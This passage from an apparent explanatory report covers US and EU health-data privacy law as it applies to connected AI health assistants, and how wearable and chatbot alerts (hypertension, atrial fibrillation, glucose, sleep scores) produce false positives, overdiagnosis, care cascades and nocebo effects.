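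Washington residents can sue under the act as well as complain to the attorney general. In February 2025, a user sued Amazon in an early test of the act, alleging that Amazon's code in other companies' apps had collected revealing location data. The complaint is an example of how people might use the act, but it doesn't tell us how courts will interpret it. People who sue must also show harm to their business or property, which may be hard for someone whose main objection is that a company learned she was pregnant.

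Nevada's law has similar consent rules but defines health data more narrowly, as information that a company uses to identify someone's health. A company that holds a revealing measurement can therefore more easily argue that it did not use the measurement that way. Nevada residents cannot sue under the law, so its effect depends on whether the attorney general enforces it.

### Lawsuits over the Flo app

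Flo's users won far more through private lawsuits than through the FTC. Their class action covered people in the United States who entered menstruation or pregnancy information into the app between November 2016 and February 2019, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc* (2026), a page by one of their law firms. The users alleged that Flo's app contained code from Meta, Google and others that let those companies eavesdrop.

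Google and the analytics company Flurry settled before trial, and Flo settled during it. On 1 August 2025 the jury found Meta liable under California privacy law. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Illegally Recorded Women’s Menstrual Data, Jury Finds* (2025) reported that Meta's code had recorded users' answers about their last period and whether they wanted to get pregnant. Meta disputed the finding, but the judge refused to overturn the verdict that September, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA courts find Meta violated privacy law*.

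The settlements with the other three companies total $59.5 million. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reported that on 29 October 2026 the judge said he would approve them but cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%. Meta could owe much more, because the users' lawyers asked for $5,000 per class member, the amount set by California's Invasion of Privacy Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). For a million eligible members, that would total $5 billion.

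The California act is a wiretapping law, so the case would be a poor model for most complaints about an AI assistant. Flo's users thought they were telling only the app about their periods, but Meta was listening in. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a blood test is deliberately communicating with OpenAI, so it would be hard to describe OpenAI as an eavesdropper. The Flo verdict is a clearer warning to companies that put advertising code in health apps.

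### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not the holder of the data provides health care. It would cover the woman's HbA1c at a German hospital and at an AI company, including an American company that offered its service to people in Germany.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception covers care by professionals with a duty of secrecy, so a hospital does not need consent for each blood test. Others cover public health and research. A consumer chatbot would usually need the user's explicit consent for stated purposes, and the user must be able to withdraw that consent as easily as she gave it.

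The Court of Justice of the European Union reads "health data" broadly. In October 2024 it held that customers' orders for medicines from a German pharmacist selling through Amazon were health data, even when the medicines needed no prescription, because an order allows conclusions about someone's health. Heart-rate records linked to a named account would very probably count too.

Three further principles of the GDPR are hard to reconcile with connected assistants. A company may collect data only for specific purposes, may collect no more than those purposes require, and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as those purposes require. Christakis points out that these products aim to gather as much health data as possible from as many sources as possible. A company could argue that a general health assistant needs a general history, but this argument is stronger for medicines and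 allergies than for ten years of hourly step counts.

Requiring explicit consent would also make it hard to train models on health conversations by default, as OpenAI now can in the United States. Each country's data protection authority can enforce the GDPR with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can claim compensation in court.

The European Health Data Space, a separate EU law, is meant to make health data easier to use. It gives patients electronic access to their records and will let those records move between countries. It also lets researchers and companies use health data for other purposes, but they must apply for a permit from a public body and usually work inside a secure system. They may not use the data to set someone's insurance premium or target advertising, and patients can opt out. The law has been in force since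 March 2025, but its main duties start in 2029, and countries will not start exchanging laboratory results until 2031.

Christakis worries that AI companies could bypass this system. A company whose users consented could study millions of health histories without a permit, while a university would need one to study hospital records. The new law partly closes this gap, since it also covers data from wellness apps and can require their makers to share it with permit holders. But it would not give the public body control over what the company learned from its own copy.

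### Did European law keep the assistants out?

Christakis argues that the companies bundled two features and so excluded Europeans from both. The first, the connection to records and wearables, raises questions under Article 9 and possibly under the EU's medical device and AI laws. The second, stronger privacy for health conversations, raises no new legal obstacle, so the companies could have offered it everywhere first and added the connections where the law allowed.

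OpenAI left most of Europe out of its January waitlist because local rules there required extra compliance work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*.

The US-only launch in July fits the argument less well, because it also left out Canadians and Japanese, which the GDPR cannot explain. Part of the reason is probably that b.well's network connects to American hospitals. Google also sells its wearable-based coach worldwide. European law therefore seems to have delayed some products, but it does not rule out combining wearables with AI.

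Christakis's other point holds up better, because nothing in the GDPR prevented OpenAI from offering Europeans the privacy protections alone. But OpenAI has since dropped the separate space for Americans and now allows training on their health conversations, so Europeans have missed less than seemed likely in March. The voluntary protection lasted less than a year, which makes it a poor substitute for a legal one. If European regulators followed Christakis's suggestion and let such products operate under supervision, they would need more than a promise.

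### What could change

The most important US proposal is the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which Republican Senator Bill Cassidy introduced on 4 November 2025. It would apply to wearables, health apps and other holders of health data that HIPAA does not cover. The Senate health committee approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026. It reported the bill to the full Senate on 4 August (U.S. Senate, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

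Under the bill, the woman could see, correct and move the health data a company held about her, and have it deleted within 30 days. The company would need her written permission to sell the data or use it for marketing, and could keep it only as long as reasonably necessary. It could not give the data to a government agency without a warrant, subpoena or similar legal order.

Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) explains that the rewritten bill would also require HHS to set binding rules on how much health data companies may use to train, test and run AI models, and to review those rules at least every three years. Removing a fixed list of identifiers would no longer be enough to treat data as anonymous. An expert would have to judge the risk of identification, which makes sense for data as distinctive as a long step-count record. The bill would ban attempts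 to re-identify people.

Users still could not sue under the bill, and much of its effect would depend on rules that HHS and the FTC would have 18 months to write. Gary Liu expects the agencies to write narrow rules for fear of lawsuits, and points to the reproductive health rule, which lasted about a year. The bill would at least give HHS explicit authority, the lack of which was that rule's weakness. State laws with stronger protections would remain in force.

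In June 2026, other members of Congress proposed a ban on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). OpenAI says it does not sell users' personal data, so a ban on sales alone might change little for its users. Such a ban would not obviously restrict a company from training models on the data or using it to target ads itself.

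The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would narrow the definition of personal data, so that a record would count as personal only for companies with reasonable means of identifying the person. EU data protection authorities opposed this change in February 2026. Another would create an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training material despite efforts to keep it out. A company whose product is designed to collect health data could not easily claim that the data got in by accident.

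The table separates adopted law from proposals.

| Measure | Status | Stage and dates |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA rule on access through apps | Adopted | Takes effect about mid-January 2027; compliance due about mid-July 2027 |
| European Health Data Space | In force since March 2025 | Main duties from 2029; laboratory results from 2031 |
| Health Information Privacy Reform Act | Proposal | Reported to the full Senate on 4 August 2026 |
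| Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act | Proposal | Passed the Senate around 1 October 2026; needs the House |
| GDPR amendments | Proposal | Commission proposal of November 2025; needs the European Parliament and Council |

*Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill* (Greig, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity bill would require health care organisations to adopt basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The bill is aimed at the health care sector and would do little about how a company uses data that a patient chose to share.

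New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December, saying it was too broad and would create uncertainty.

### Should the law follow the data or the company?

HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the information. Cassidy's bill would make protection depend on what the information is, as the GDPR and Washington's law largely do. The argument for this is that an HbA1c of 6.1% reveals the same thing about the woman whether her hospital or OpenAI holds it, and an employer or insurer could misuse either copy. Most people also don't know which companies HIPAA covers.

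Opponents of a broad law worry about its cost and scope. Almost any data can reveal something about health, including a supermarket receipt for prenatal vitamins or a phone's location outside a clinic. A two-person company with a running app might need legal advice, new consent screens and a system for deletion requests, while Google could spread the same expense over millions of customers. The law could therefore protect large companies from competition. Alston & Bird expect resistance from digital health companies, app developers and the advertising technology industry.

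The usual reply is that the cost of complying depends mostly on what a company does with the data. Washington's law does not require extra consent for uses that are needed to provide the requested service, so a company whose app only plans runs has less to do than one that also sells its users' data. This answers only part of the objection, because even the first company needs a privacy notice and a way to delete data, and it still faces the risk of lawsuits over unclear definitions.

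A narrower law could extend HIPAA-like duties to companies that import medical records. It would be easier to apply and would cover OpenAI's copy of the blood test. But it would not cover Garmin, which may hold ten years of the woman's heart rate and sleep data but no medical records.

Gary Liu would instead make the duties stricter for data that reveals more, so a fertility log would get more protection than a step count. He fears that cautious agencies will treat both alike. His approach would spare small companies some expense, but it is hard to tell which data reveals more, because Apple's researchers could predict pregnancy fairly well without any menstrual data. The strictest duties might work better if they applied when a company makes or uses a sensitive inference, whatever data it started from. Regulators would then need access to the company's systems, because a user cannot see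 what a model has inferred about her.

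## Alerts, false positives and over-medicalisation

Some of what a model infers reaches the user as an alert. An alert can lead her to treatment for a condition she did not know she had. It can also send her to a doctor about a condition she does not have (a false positive), or about one that would never have troubled her (overdiagnosis). A better sensor would prevent some false positives but make overdiagnosis more common.

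A false positive is an alert for a condition the person does not have. For example, a man's watch alerts him to possible high blood pressure, but every cuff reading he takes over the next week is normal.

An incidental finding is a real abnormality that turns up during a search for something else. The Apple Heart Study looked for atrial fibrillation but also picked up other clinically important rhythm problems, according to Stanford Medicine (2019). Such a finding may save someone's life or lead to months of tests on something harmless.

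Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. Suppose a watch picks up brief episodes of atrial fibrillation in a 72-year-old woman. Her doctor confirms them and prescribes a blood thinner, but she would never have had a stroke even without it. The drug raises her risk of bleeding and does her no good. Neither she nor her doctor can know that the treatment is unnecessary, because they cannot see what would have happened without it.

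Over-medicalisation is broader and can occur without an error or a diagnosis. Green, Haase and Spalletta (2025), in *Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence*, interviewed 43 Danish general practitioners (GPs). One described patients who come in and say "My watch tells me that I'm not sleeping well", and who would not have worried without the watch. In this GP's experience, most such worries have no medical consequences, and they can take up time needed for a more important problem.

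A more accurate device would cause fewer false positives, but Green and colleagues point out that it can increase overdiagnosis because it also detects more mild cases.

### How often a blood pressure alert is right

The significance of an Apple Watch alert for hypertension, or lasting high blood pressure, depends heavily on who is wearing the watch. A machine-learning model scores the pulse signals that the watch collects over 30 days, and the phone shows an alert if the scores form a suspicious pattern. The feature does not give blood pressure readings. Apple intends it for adults aged 22 and over who have no diagnosis of hypertension and are not pregnant.

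The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, cleared the feature in September 2025. Apple's evidence, which the FDA (2025) published with its decision, comes from 2,229 people who wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. An average of at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic counted as hypertension. The feature's sensitivity was 41.2% and its specificity 92.3%.

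The share of its alerts that are right, or positive predictive value, follows from these two figures and the prevalence, the share of users who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users, 10% have hypertension without knowing it. The watch flags 41.2% of these 1,000 people, or 412 true alerts. It also flags 7.7% of the 9,000 people without hypertension, or 693 false alerts. Of the 1,105 alerts, 412 (37%) are therefore correct. The table compares this with a group in which 30% have hypertension.

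| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right | People flagged for each case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 412 | 693 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 1,236 | 539 | 70% | 1.4 |

Researchers in Utah and Pennsylvania did the same calculation for US adults, using a national health survey. According to the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026), an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 14% to 47% for someone under 30, and from 45% to 81% for someone 60 or over. Across all eligible adults, about 69% of alerts would be right, according to ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*.

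These results match a calculation that assumes the same sensitivity and specificity at every age. But in Apple's study, the feature was more likely to flag older people, whether or not they had hypertension. Alerts may therefore be somewhat more reliable than estimated for younger users and somewhat less reliable for older users.

Cardiovascular Business' *FDA clears Apple Watch algorithm for detecting hypertension* reported that the feature was expected to help notify about a million people in its first year. If a million people were alerted and 69% of the alerts were correct, about 310,000 people would get a false alert.

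People just below the cut-off for hypertension would receive a disproportionate share of these false alerts. The feature wrongly flagged 7.7% of everyone without hypertension but only 4.7% of those with fully normal blood pressure. Where to set the cut-off is a judgement. American guidelines use 130 over 80, while European ones generally use 140 over 90 for readings taken in the clinic. With a lower cut-off, some false alerts count as correct and some people previously considered healthy are classed as having hypertension, although their blood pressure has not changed.

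### Why more measurements mean more alarms

The hypertension feature screens for one condition, but a connected assistant may check many measures at once, and each adds a chance of a false alarm.

Suppose software checks 20 metrics, each of which flags 5% of healthy people. If the metrics are independent, the chance that a healthy person avoids every flag is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. About 64% of healthy people would therefore get at least one false alarm.

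Real metrics are correlated, so flags tend to occur together. A late night with wine, for example, can raise resting heart rate, lower heart-rate variability and shorten sleep. With 20 metrics that each flag 5% of healthy people, the average is still one flag per person, but fewer people get any. If all 20 metrics moved in perfect step, 5% of people would get 20 flags each and everyone else would get none. For metrics that tend to move together, the share of people with at least one flag lies between that 5% and the 64% expected if the metrics were independent.

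When measurements are correlated, fewer people get a false alarm, but the remaining alarms look more convincing. Three flags on the same morning seem like three separate pieces of evidence, when one bad night may have caused them all. If each flag alone would double the odds that the user is getting ill, a model that treated the three as independent would multiply the odds by eight, when the right factor might be close to two.

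Repeating a test also produces more false alerts. Apple analysed data from people who had six separate 30-day hypertension checks over two years. If errors were independent, 38% of those without hypertension would have got at least one false alert. About 14% did, and most of them got their first alert in the first month. The estimate is based on only 187 people, but it suggests that the feature consistently misreads certain people, perhaps because of how their blood vessels behave. A second alert from the same watch is therefore weak confirmation of the first. A cuff reading is much stronger confirmation, because a cuff measures pressure differently and is unlikely to repeat the watch's mistake.

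Software that compares users with their own past can produce alarms by design. If "unusual" means outside the range that covers 95% of a user's days, the software will flag each metric on about 18 days a year, however healthy the user is.

### Atrial fibrillation alerts

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting properly. Blood can pool there and form a clot, which causes a stroke if it reaches the brain. Episodes often come and go without symptoms. Doctors can prescribe anticoagulants, or blood thinners, which help prevent clots but make bleeding more likely.

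Two very large studies tested whether wrist devices could find people with atrial fibrillation. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) studied the Apple Watch, and *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) studied Fitbit devices. In both, software looked for an irregular pulse, and the people it flagged could see a doctor by video and receive by post an ECG patch that recorded the heart's electrical activity for up to a week. Apple and Fitbit each funded the study of their own product.

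| | Apple Heart Study | Fitbit Heart Study |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| People notified | 2,161 (0.5%) | 4,728 (1.0%) |
| Notified people with usable patch data | 450 | 1,057 |
| Atrial fibrillation found on the patch | 153 (34%) | 340 (32%) |
| People with another alert while wearing the patch | 86 | 225 |
| Atrial fibrillation at the time of that alert | 72 (84%) | 221 (98%) |

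The patch detected atrial fibrillation in only a third of the people with usable patch data. The true share was probably higher, because people typically put the patch on two to three weeks after the alert, and the condition may not have returned during the week they wore it.

The 84% and 98% figures come from alerts that went off while the person was wearing the patch, so cardiologists could check the rhythm at that moment. Lubitz and colleagues caution that these figures may be too high for a first alert. Everyone in this group had already had one alert, so they were more likely than other users to have the condition. The reliability of a first alert probably lies between the low and the high figures. A more exact estimate is difficult because almost four in five notified people never supplied usable patch data.

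In the Apple study, only 0.5% of participants got an alert, which is reassuring for any one user. But the University of Utah estimates that about 30 million people in the United States use an Apple Watch. At the same rate, roughly 150,000 of them would get an alert in four months.

Many of the people alerted would be fairly young. In the Fitbit study, 3.6% of participants aged 65 and over got an alert, against 0.7% of younger participants. But the younger group was so much larger that it received 56% of the alerts. Younger people with atrial fibrillation usually have a lower risk of stroke, so even a correct alert may not change their treatment.

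### Does finding it early prevent strokes?

The Apple and Fitbit studies had no comparison group, so they could not show whether the alerts made people better off. The LOOP trial, a Danish study that Green and colleagues discuss, had one. It enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 with risk factors for stroke and gave some of them an implanted heart monitor. Over about five years, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 32% of the monitored group and about 12% of the others. Diagnosis normally led to treatment with blood thinners.

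The monitored group nevertheless had no significant reduction in deaths or in strokes and related clots, and it had slightly more bleeding. LOOP's investigators concluded that "not all atrial fibrillation is worth screening for".

A statistically non-significant result does not rule out a modest benefit. An implanted monitor can also catch much shorter episodes than a watch can. Fitbit's software sends an alert only after at least 30 minutes of irregular pulse while the wearer is still. Half of the people whose patch confirmed atrial fibrillation had an episode lasting seven hours or more. Lubitz and colleagues note that longer episodes are linked to a higher risk of stroke, so the people a watch flags may have more to gain from treatment than many of those in LOOP. But they are also younger on average, which leaves less risk to reduce.

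Other screening trials have had mixed results. In GUARD-AF, a trial in US adults aged 70 and over, screening did not reduce strokes, according to Healio's *Mass ECG screening for atrial fibrillation in older adults* (2024). STROKESTOP had a more favourable result. After a median of 6.9 years, the group invited to screening had fewer events on a combined measure of strokes, clots, serious bleeding and deaths, according to Physician's Weekly. The combined measure does not show that strokes alone fell. But people who declined the invitation still counted in the screened group, which would have made any benefit look smaller.

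Two newer trials found more cases of atrial fibrillation but did not settle whether finding them helps patients. AMALFI, a UK trial of 5,040 older people with an average age of 78, tested ECG patches sent by post. The American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025) describes the long-term rise in diagnoses and in the use of blood thinners as modest. The EQUAL trial tested the Apple Watch in 437 people aged 65 and over with a raised risk of stroke. Over six months, doctors found new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of those with a watch and 2.3% of those with standard care, according to epocrates' *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (2026). RTTNews' *Apple Watch Improves Early Detection of Atrial Fibrillation, Study Finds* gives the numbers as 21 and 5 people, and reports that 57% of the 21 had no symptoms. The trial had too few cases to show a difference in strokes.

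The Heartline trial is a more direct test of whether a watch helps. *The Heartline Experience* describes a trial of 34,244 Americans aged 65 and over, with three people assigned to a watch for every one without, that looks at treatment and health outcomes as well as diagnoses. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* said the trial's results were due at a cardiology conference in late March 2026.

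The SAFER trial in England is larger still, with more than 89,000 participants from 197 GP practices, according to NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre's *Cambridge-led study becomes largest randomised atrial fibrillation screening trial ever undertaken* (2025). Its researchers expect to finish follow-up in 2027. They screen with a handheld ECG device, so the trial can show whether finding atrial fibrillation early prevents strokes, but not whether a watch is a good way to find it.

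For now, the case for screening is stronger for some groups than others. Green and colleagues report that neither the US Preventive Services Task Force nor the European Society of Cardiology recommends screening everyone. EQUAL's senior investigator, quoted by TCTMD, notes that the European guideline does recommend it for people aged 75 and over, and from 65 for those with a risk factor. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may gain the most, because they bleed less often on blood thinners than very old patients and lose more healthy years to a stroke. Watch companies sell to adults of all ages, so their customer base does not closely match any of these groups.

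### What happens after an alert

An alert can start a care cascade, in which a follow-up test turns up something else that leads to more tests. One of the Danish GPs gave the example of several patients who came in after their watches warned of atrial fibrillation. The GP could not use the watch data for a diagnosis, so recorded ECGs in the clinic, which showed nothing. The GP then sent the patients to a cardiologist, who monitored their hearts for several days.

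Most people who get such an alert seem to act on it. Of the 1,376 notified people in the Apple study who returned a survey, 57% had contacted a health care provider outside the study. The share is 76% if contact with the study's own video doctors is included, according to Stanford Medicine. People who answer surveys may be more diligent than those who don't, so the share among everyone notified could be lower.

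Doctors also tend to order tests. Manninger, Kosiuk and colleagues (2020), in *Role of wearable rhythm recordings in clinical decision making*, asked 417 physicians, most of them heart specialists, what they would do for a patient without symptoms whose device had recorded 30 seconds of possible atrial fibrillation. If the recording was an ECG, 87% would investigate further and 44% would start blood thinners in a patient whose stroke risk justified them. For a recording from an optical pulse sensor, the figures were 79% and 14%. Most physicians therefore seem unwilling to treat on a pulse signal alone, which protects patients from some errors, but they are nearly as willing to order tests as after an ECG.

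*An Apple (Watch) a Day*, published in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, mentions a 2020 case study in which atrial fibrillation notifications led to repeated, unnecessary visits to emergency rooms, urgent care and doctors. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

*Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* reports on 86 people who had reported an irregular heartbeat alarm from a device at home, five of whom turned out to have atrial fibrillation. More than 80% of the alarms came from a home blood pressure monitor and very few from a watch, so the study provides little evidence about how accurate watches are. It does show how many people may need checking when several devices in one home monitor for the same problem.

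The financial cost is harder to estimate. Lubitz and colleagues had no access to medical records, so they could not count the visits and tests that followed Fitbit's alerts. Green and colleagues object that manufacturers sell the devices while patients, doctors and health systems pay for the follow-up. Volpato, del Río Carral and colleagues (2021), in *General Practitioners' Perceptions of the Use of Wearable Electronic Health Monitoring Devices*, recorded discussions among 19 Swiss GPs in 2018. The GPs liked the idea of patients knowing their own bodies better, but feared a heavier workload and an overly medicalised view of health.

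The burden also depends on the condition. After a hypertension alert, Apple encourages users to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and consult their doctor (Lin, 2026, *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*). A blood pressure cuff is cheap, and its readings usually confirm or rule out hypertension. A normal ECG after an atrial fibrillation alert is much less conclusive, because the rhythm may have returned to normal by then. The doctor must either stop without an answer or monitor the patient for longer, which finds more of the brief episodes that may not need treatment.

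### Glucose sensors for people without diabetes

A continuous glucose monitor is a patch with a thin filament that measures sugar in the fluid under the skin every few minutes. Manufacturers developed these sensors for people with diabetes, who use the readings to adjust their food and medicine. Since 2024, American adults who do not use insulin have been able to buy some of them without a prescription.

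The woman with the Garmin watch has an HbA1c of 6.1%, which counts as prediabetes, so she might reasonably try a sensor to learn which meals raise her glucose most. A friend with a normal HbA1c would mostly see healthy changes, because everyone's glucose rises after a meal and falls again as insulin takes effect. An app that labels each rise a "spike" can make an ordinary lunch seem like a problem to solve, which is over-medicalisation even when every reading is correct.

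The readings are also easy to compare with the wrong standard. In one test for prediabetes, a person drinks a measured amount of sugar, and a glucose level of 140 milligrams per decilitre or more two hours later counts as abnormal. A healthy person's glucose may briefly pass 140 after a large bowl of rice, but this isn't equivalent because the test measures how far glucose has fallen after two hours, not its peak. A chatbot that applies the 140 threshold without data on when the person ate could easily mistake a brief peak for an abnormal result.

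Glucose sensors can also produce false positives. Sleeping on the arm with the sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and cause a false low reading. Overdiagnosis is possible too, since some people with prediabetes never develop diabetes.

A US project called P100, though not a trial of glucose sensors, collected a very large amount of data from 108 people without symptoms and gave them health coaches. According to Green and colleagues, every participant was found to have a risk factor or a "predisease" such as prediabetes. The project's leaders presented these findings as chances to improve health through lifestyle changes, not as diagnoses. Critics replied that the project had no control group and tracked risk factors for only a short time, so it could not show whether the coaching did more good than harm.

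The argument for sensors is that better food and more exercise carry little risk, and that people may respond more to their own glucose curve than to a leaflet. The Danish GPs were sceptical about this kind of motivation, since in their experience most people struggle to keep up healthier habits even when they know their own risk is high. The advice itself could also do harm, because someone who avoids every food that raises glucose may give up fruit and whole grains and so eat worse.

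### How a chatbot can add to the cascade

The Apple Watch's hypertension feature, which the FDA reviewed, sends a fixed alert about one condition, whereas a chatbot can discuss any change in any measure for as long as the user keeps asking.

Suppose the woman asks why her resting heart rate has risen from 58 to 66. The model might list a poor night's sleep, alcohol, a cold, hard training, anaemia and an overactive thyroid. The list is accurate, but it puts rare causes next to common ones, and she may focus on the one that frightens her. She remembers that she has been tired and a little warm lately, and tells the model. The thyroid explanation now seems to fit better, and the model suggests a blood test.

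The earlier arithmetic also applies if her doctor orders a broad panel of 20 tests. Laboratories commonly set their normal ranges to include 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person has a good chance of at least one result outside the range. She can show that result to the chatbot, which will offer an explanation for it too. Each step is reasonable, even though a warm bedroom may have set off the whole sequence.

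Access to medical records could make this worse, because a long history gives a model more old findings to connect with a new reading. Extra context did not reliably restrain the small models Zhu and colleagues tested.

A chatbot could also stop a cascade early. It could tell a healthy 28-year-old that a hypertension alert at that age is wrong about half the time, and explain how to check with a cuff. Unlike an ordinary alert, it could ask about alcohol, illness and training before it mentions the thyroid. Such questions removed most of the false warnings in Chakraborty's one-person migraine trial.

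It is therefore unclear whether chatbots lengthen or shorten cascades overall, and the fear that they lengthen them rests more on a plausible mechanism than on measurements. Apple has begun a study that could help, for which it plans to recruit 200,000 people in the United States to learn how they use conversational health AI, as Landi (2026) reports in *HLTH26*. To answer this question, the study would have to link people's conversations to the appointments, tests and diagnoses that followed.

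### Weighing the benefits

The benefits of early detection are clearest for hypertension. Cardiovascular Business' *New Apple Watch Ultra 3 makes early hypertension detection a priority* cites official US figures showing that nearly half of adults have hypertension and only about one in four of them have it under control. The condition was a primary or contributing cause of 664,470 deaths in 2023. Lin adds that many adults have no regular source of care and do not know their blood pressure is high.

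A hypertension alert also avoids the main weakness of an atrial fibrillation alert, because doctors can confirm hypertension cheaply and treat it with effective drugs. In the group with 30% prevalence, 1,236 of 10,000 users would learn that they had undiagnosed hypertension. Another 539 would get a false alert, spend a week measuring their blood pressure with a cuff and perhaps see a doctor. That seems worthwhile, provided people confirm the alert before they accept treatment. It is less worthwhile for users under 30, because more than half of their alerts would be false. The people who most need the alert may also be the least likely to own an Apple Watch.

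The balance is less certain for atrial fibrillation. EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges* defends smartwatch detection, rightly arguing that early detection is not overdiagnosis when earlier treatment meaningfully reduces risk. But LOOP and the later trials have left in doubt whether treatment does so for people without symptoms.

Resolving this would take trials that randomly assign people to receive alerts or not and then compare the outcomes, because better accuracy figures cannot settle it. For atrial fibrillation, the trials would need to compare strokes, major bleeding and deaths. For hypertension, they could first compare how many people have their blood pressure under control after a year, and later count heart attacks and strokes. For glucose sensors, the main outcome would be how many people develop diabetes. Each trial should also count visits, tests and new prescriptions to measure the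 burden of the care that follows alerts. A third group given both alerts and a chatbot would show what the chatbot adds.

Such a trial can also reveal overdiagnosis, which no doctor can see in a single patient. If alerts only bring diagnoses forward, the group without alerts should catch up over the years as its members develop symptoms. If it never catches up but has no more strokes than the group with alerts, many of the extra diagnoses were probably unnecessary.

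Green and colleagues object that companies now launch a feature first and gather evidence from its users afterwards, which turns customers into research subjects. A randomised trial before launch could still include the very large numbers of users that companies can argue they need to detect rare outcomes such as strokes. Fitbit ran its study by unlocking the algorithm from a central server for people who had consented. A company could unlock a new alert in the same way for a random half of its volunteers and compare the two halves before offering it to everyone.

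## How feedback changes the person being measured

An alert can affect the person who receives it even if no doctor, test or treatment follows. It can worry her, and worry changes some of the signals her watch measures. It can also lead her to go to bed earlier or skip a glass of wine, which changes those signals too. A later reading may therefore partly reflect her reaction to an earlier one.

### How a label can seem to confirm itself

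Suppose the woman with the Garmin watch is sitting in a meeting after two cups of coffee. Her heart rate is 88, which is high for her at rest. Software labels this "high stress" and sends an alert to her watch. She had felt fine, but now she worries that something is wrong, and her heart rate rises to 95. She takes the second reading as proof that the label was right, although the coffee explains the first reading and the alert helps explain the second.

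In *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, Lee and Calvo (2026) warn that AI assistants connected to sensors can create such loops. Harm caused by expecting harm is called a nocebo effect, the opposite of a placebo effect. Lee and Calvo think the risk is greatest with messages the assistant sends unprompted, which can arrive when the user is busy, in company or already anxious.

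The feedback loop is slower with sleep. After a poor score, the woman may blame a bad night's sleep for tiredness she would otherwise have ignored. She may also try harder to sleep, which tends to make sleep harder. Pham (2026) explains in *Orthosomnia* that sleep depends partly on not trying, and that effort and self-monitoring keep people alert.

Even a sensible-looking response to a bad sleep score can lower the next one. Suppose a woman usually sleeps for seven of the eight hours she spends in bed, a sleep efficiency of 88%. After a bad score she goes to bed an hour and a half earlier but still sleeps for seven hours, so her efficiency falls to 74%.

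The same loop can also help her. If she gives up late coffee because of a poor score and then sleeps better, the next score reflects a real improvement. Giving up the coffee removes a cause of the poor score, whereas the nocebo effect comes from believing the score, whether or not it is true.

In daily life, it is hard to separate the effect of sleeping badly from the effect of seeing a bad sleep score, because a bad night usually produces both tiredness and a bad score. Researchers can separate them by randomly giving people false good or bad scores. The two groups should have slept equally well on average, so any later difference between them comes from what they were told.

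### False reports about sleep

*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) describes the experiment most like using a sleep tracker. Actigraphy estimates sleep from movement, usually at the wrist. The researchers gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that displayed an invented sleep efficiency result when they got up. The result was poor for 32 of them and good for the other 31.

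That evening, the group given bad news felt less alert (an effect size of 0.79) and more sleepy and tired (0.55). These effect sizes are the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect size of 0.79 means that the average person given bad news felt less alert than about 79% of those given good news.

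Mood and alertness rose more by noon in the group told that they had slept well than in the other group. Both groups received feedback, so some of the difference may be a benefit of good news. The two groups performed almost equally well on a test of vigilance (0.12), so the false result changed how people felt more than how they performed.

Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, found that false feedback about sleep affected test performance. They attached sensors to 50 students and pretended to calculate how much of the previous night each had spent in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. They told some students that their share was 16.2%, below average, and others that it was 28.7%, above average. The students then took a demanding test in which they heard a number every 1.6 seconds and added it to the one before. Those given the low figure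 got 22 of 50 answers right on average, against 35 for those given the high one. The students' own assessment of how well they had slept made no difference to their scores.

The experimenter in this study knew what each student had been told and could have unintentionally influenced the result. Draganich and Erdal therefore repeated it with 114 students, some of whom received no false figure, and used a tester who did not know which group each student was in. The gap shrank from 13 points to six, which is still an effect size of about 0.8. False feedback also affected a word-finding task, but not tests of matching symbols to numbers or remembering digits. The second experiment is better evidence than the first, but the same researchers ran both, with students who had not been deprived of sleep.

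The Conversation's *Think positively about sleep by all means* criticises how the researchers reached their conclusions and points out that lost sleep also affects stress hormones, glucose metabolism and immunity. An encouraging sleep score would not obviously reverse these effects.

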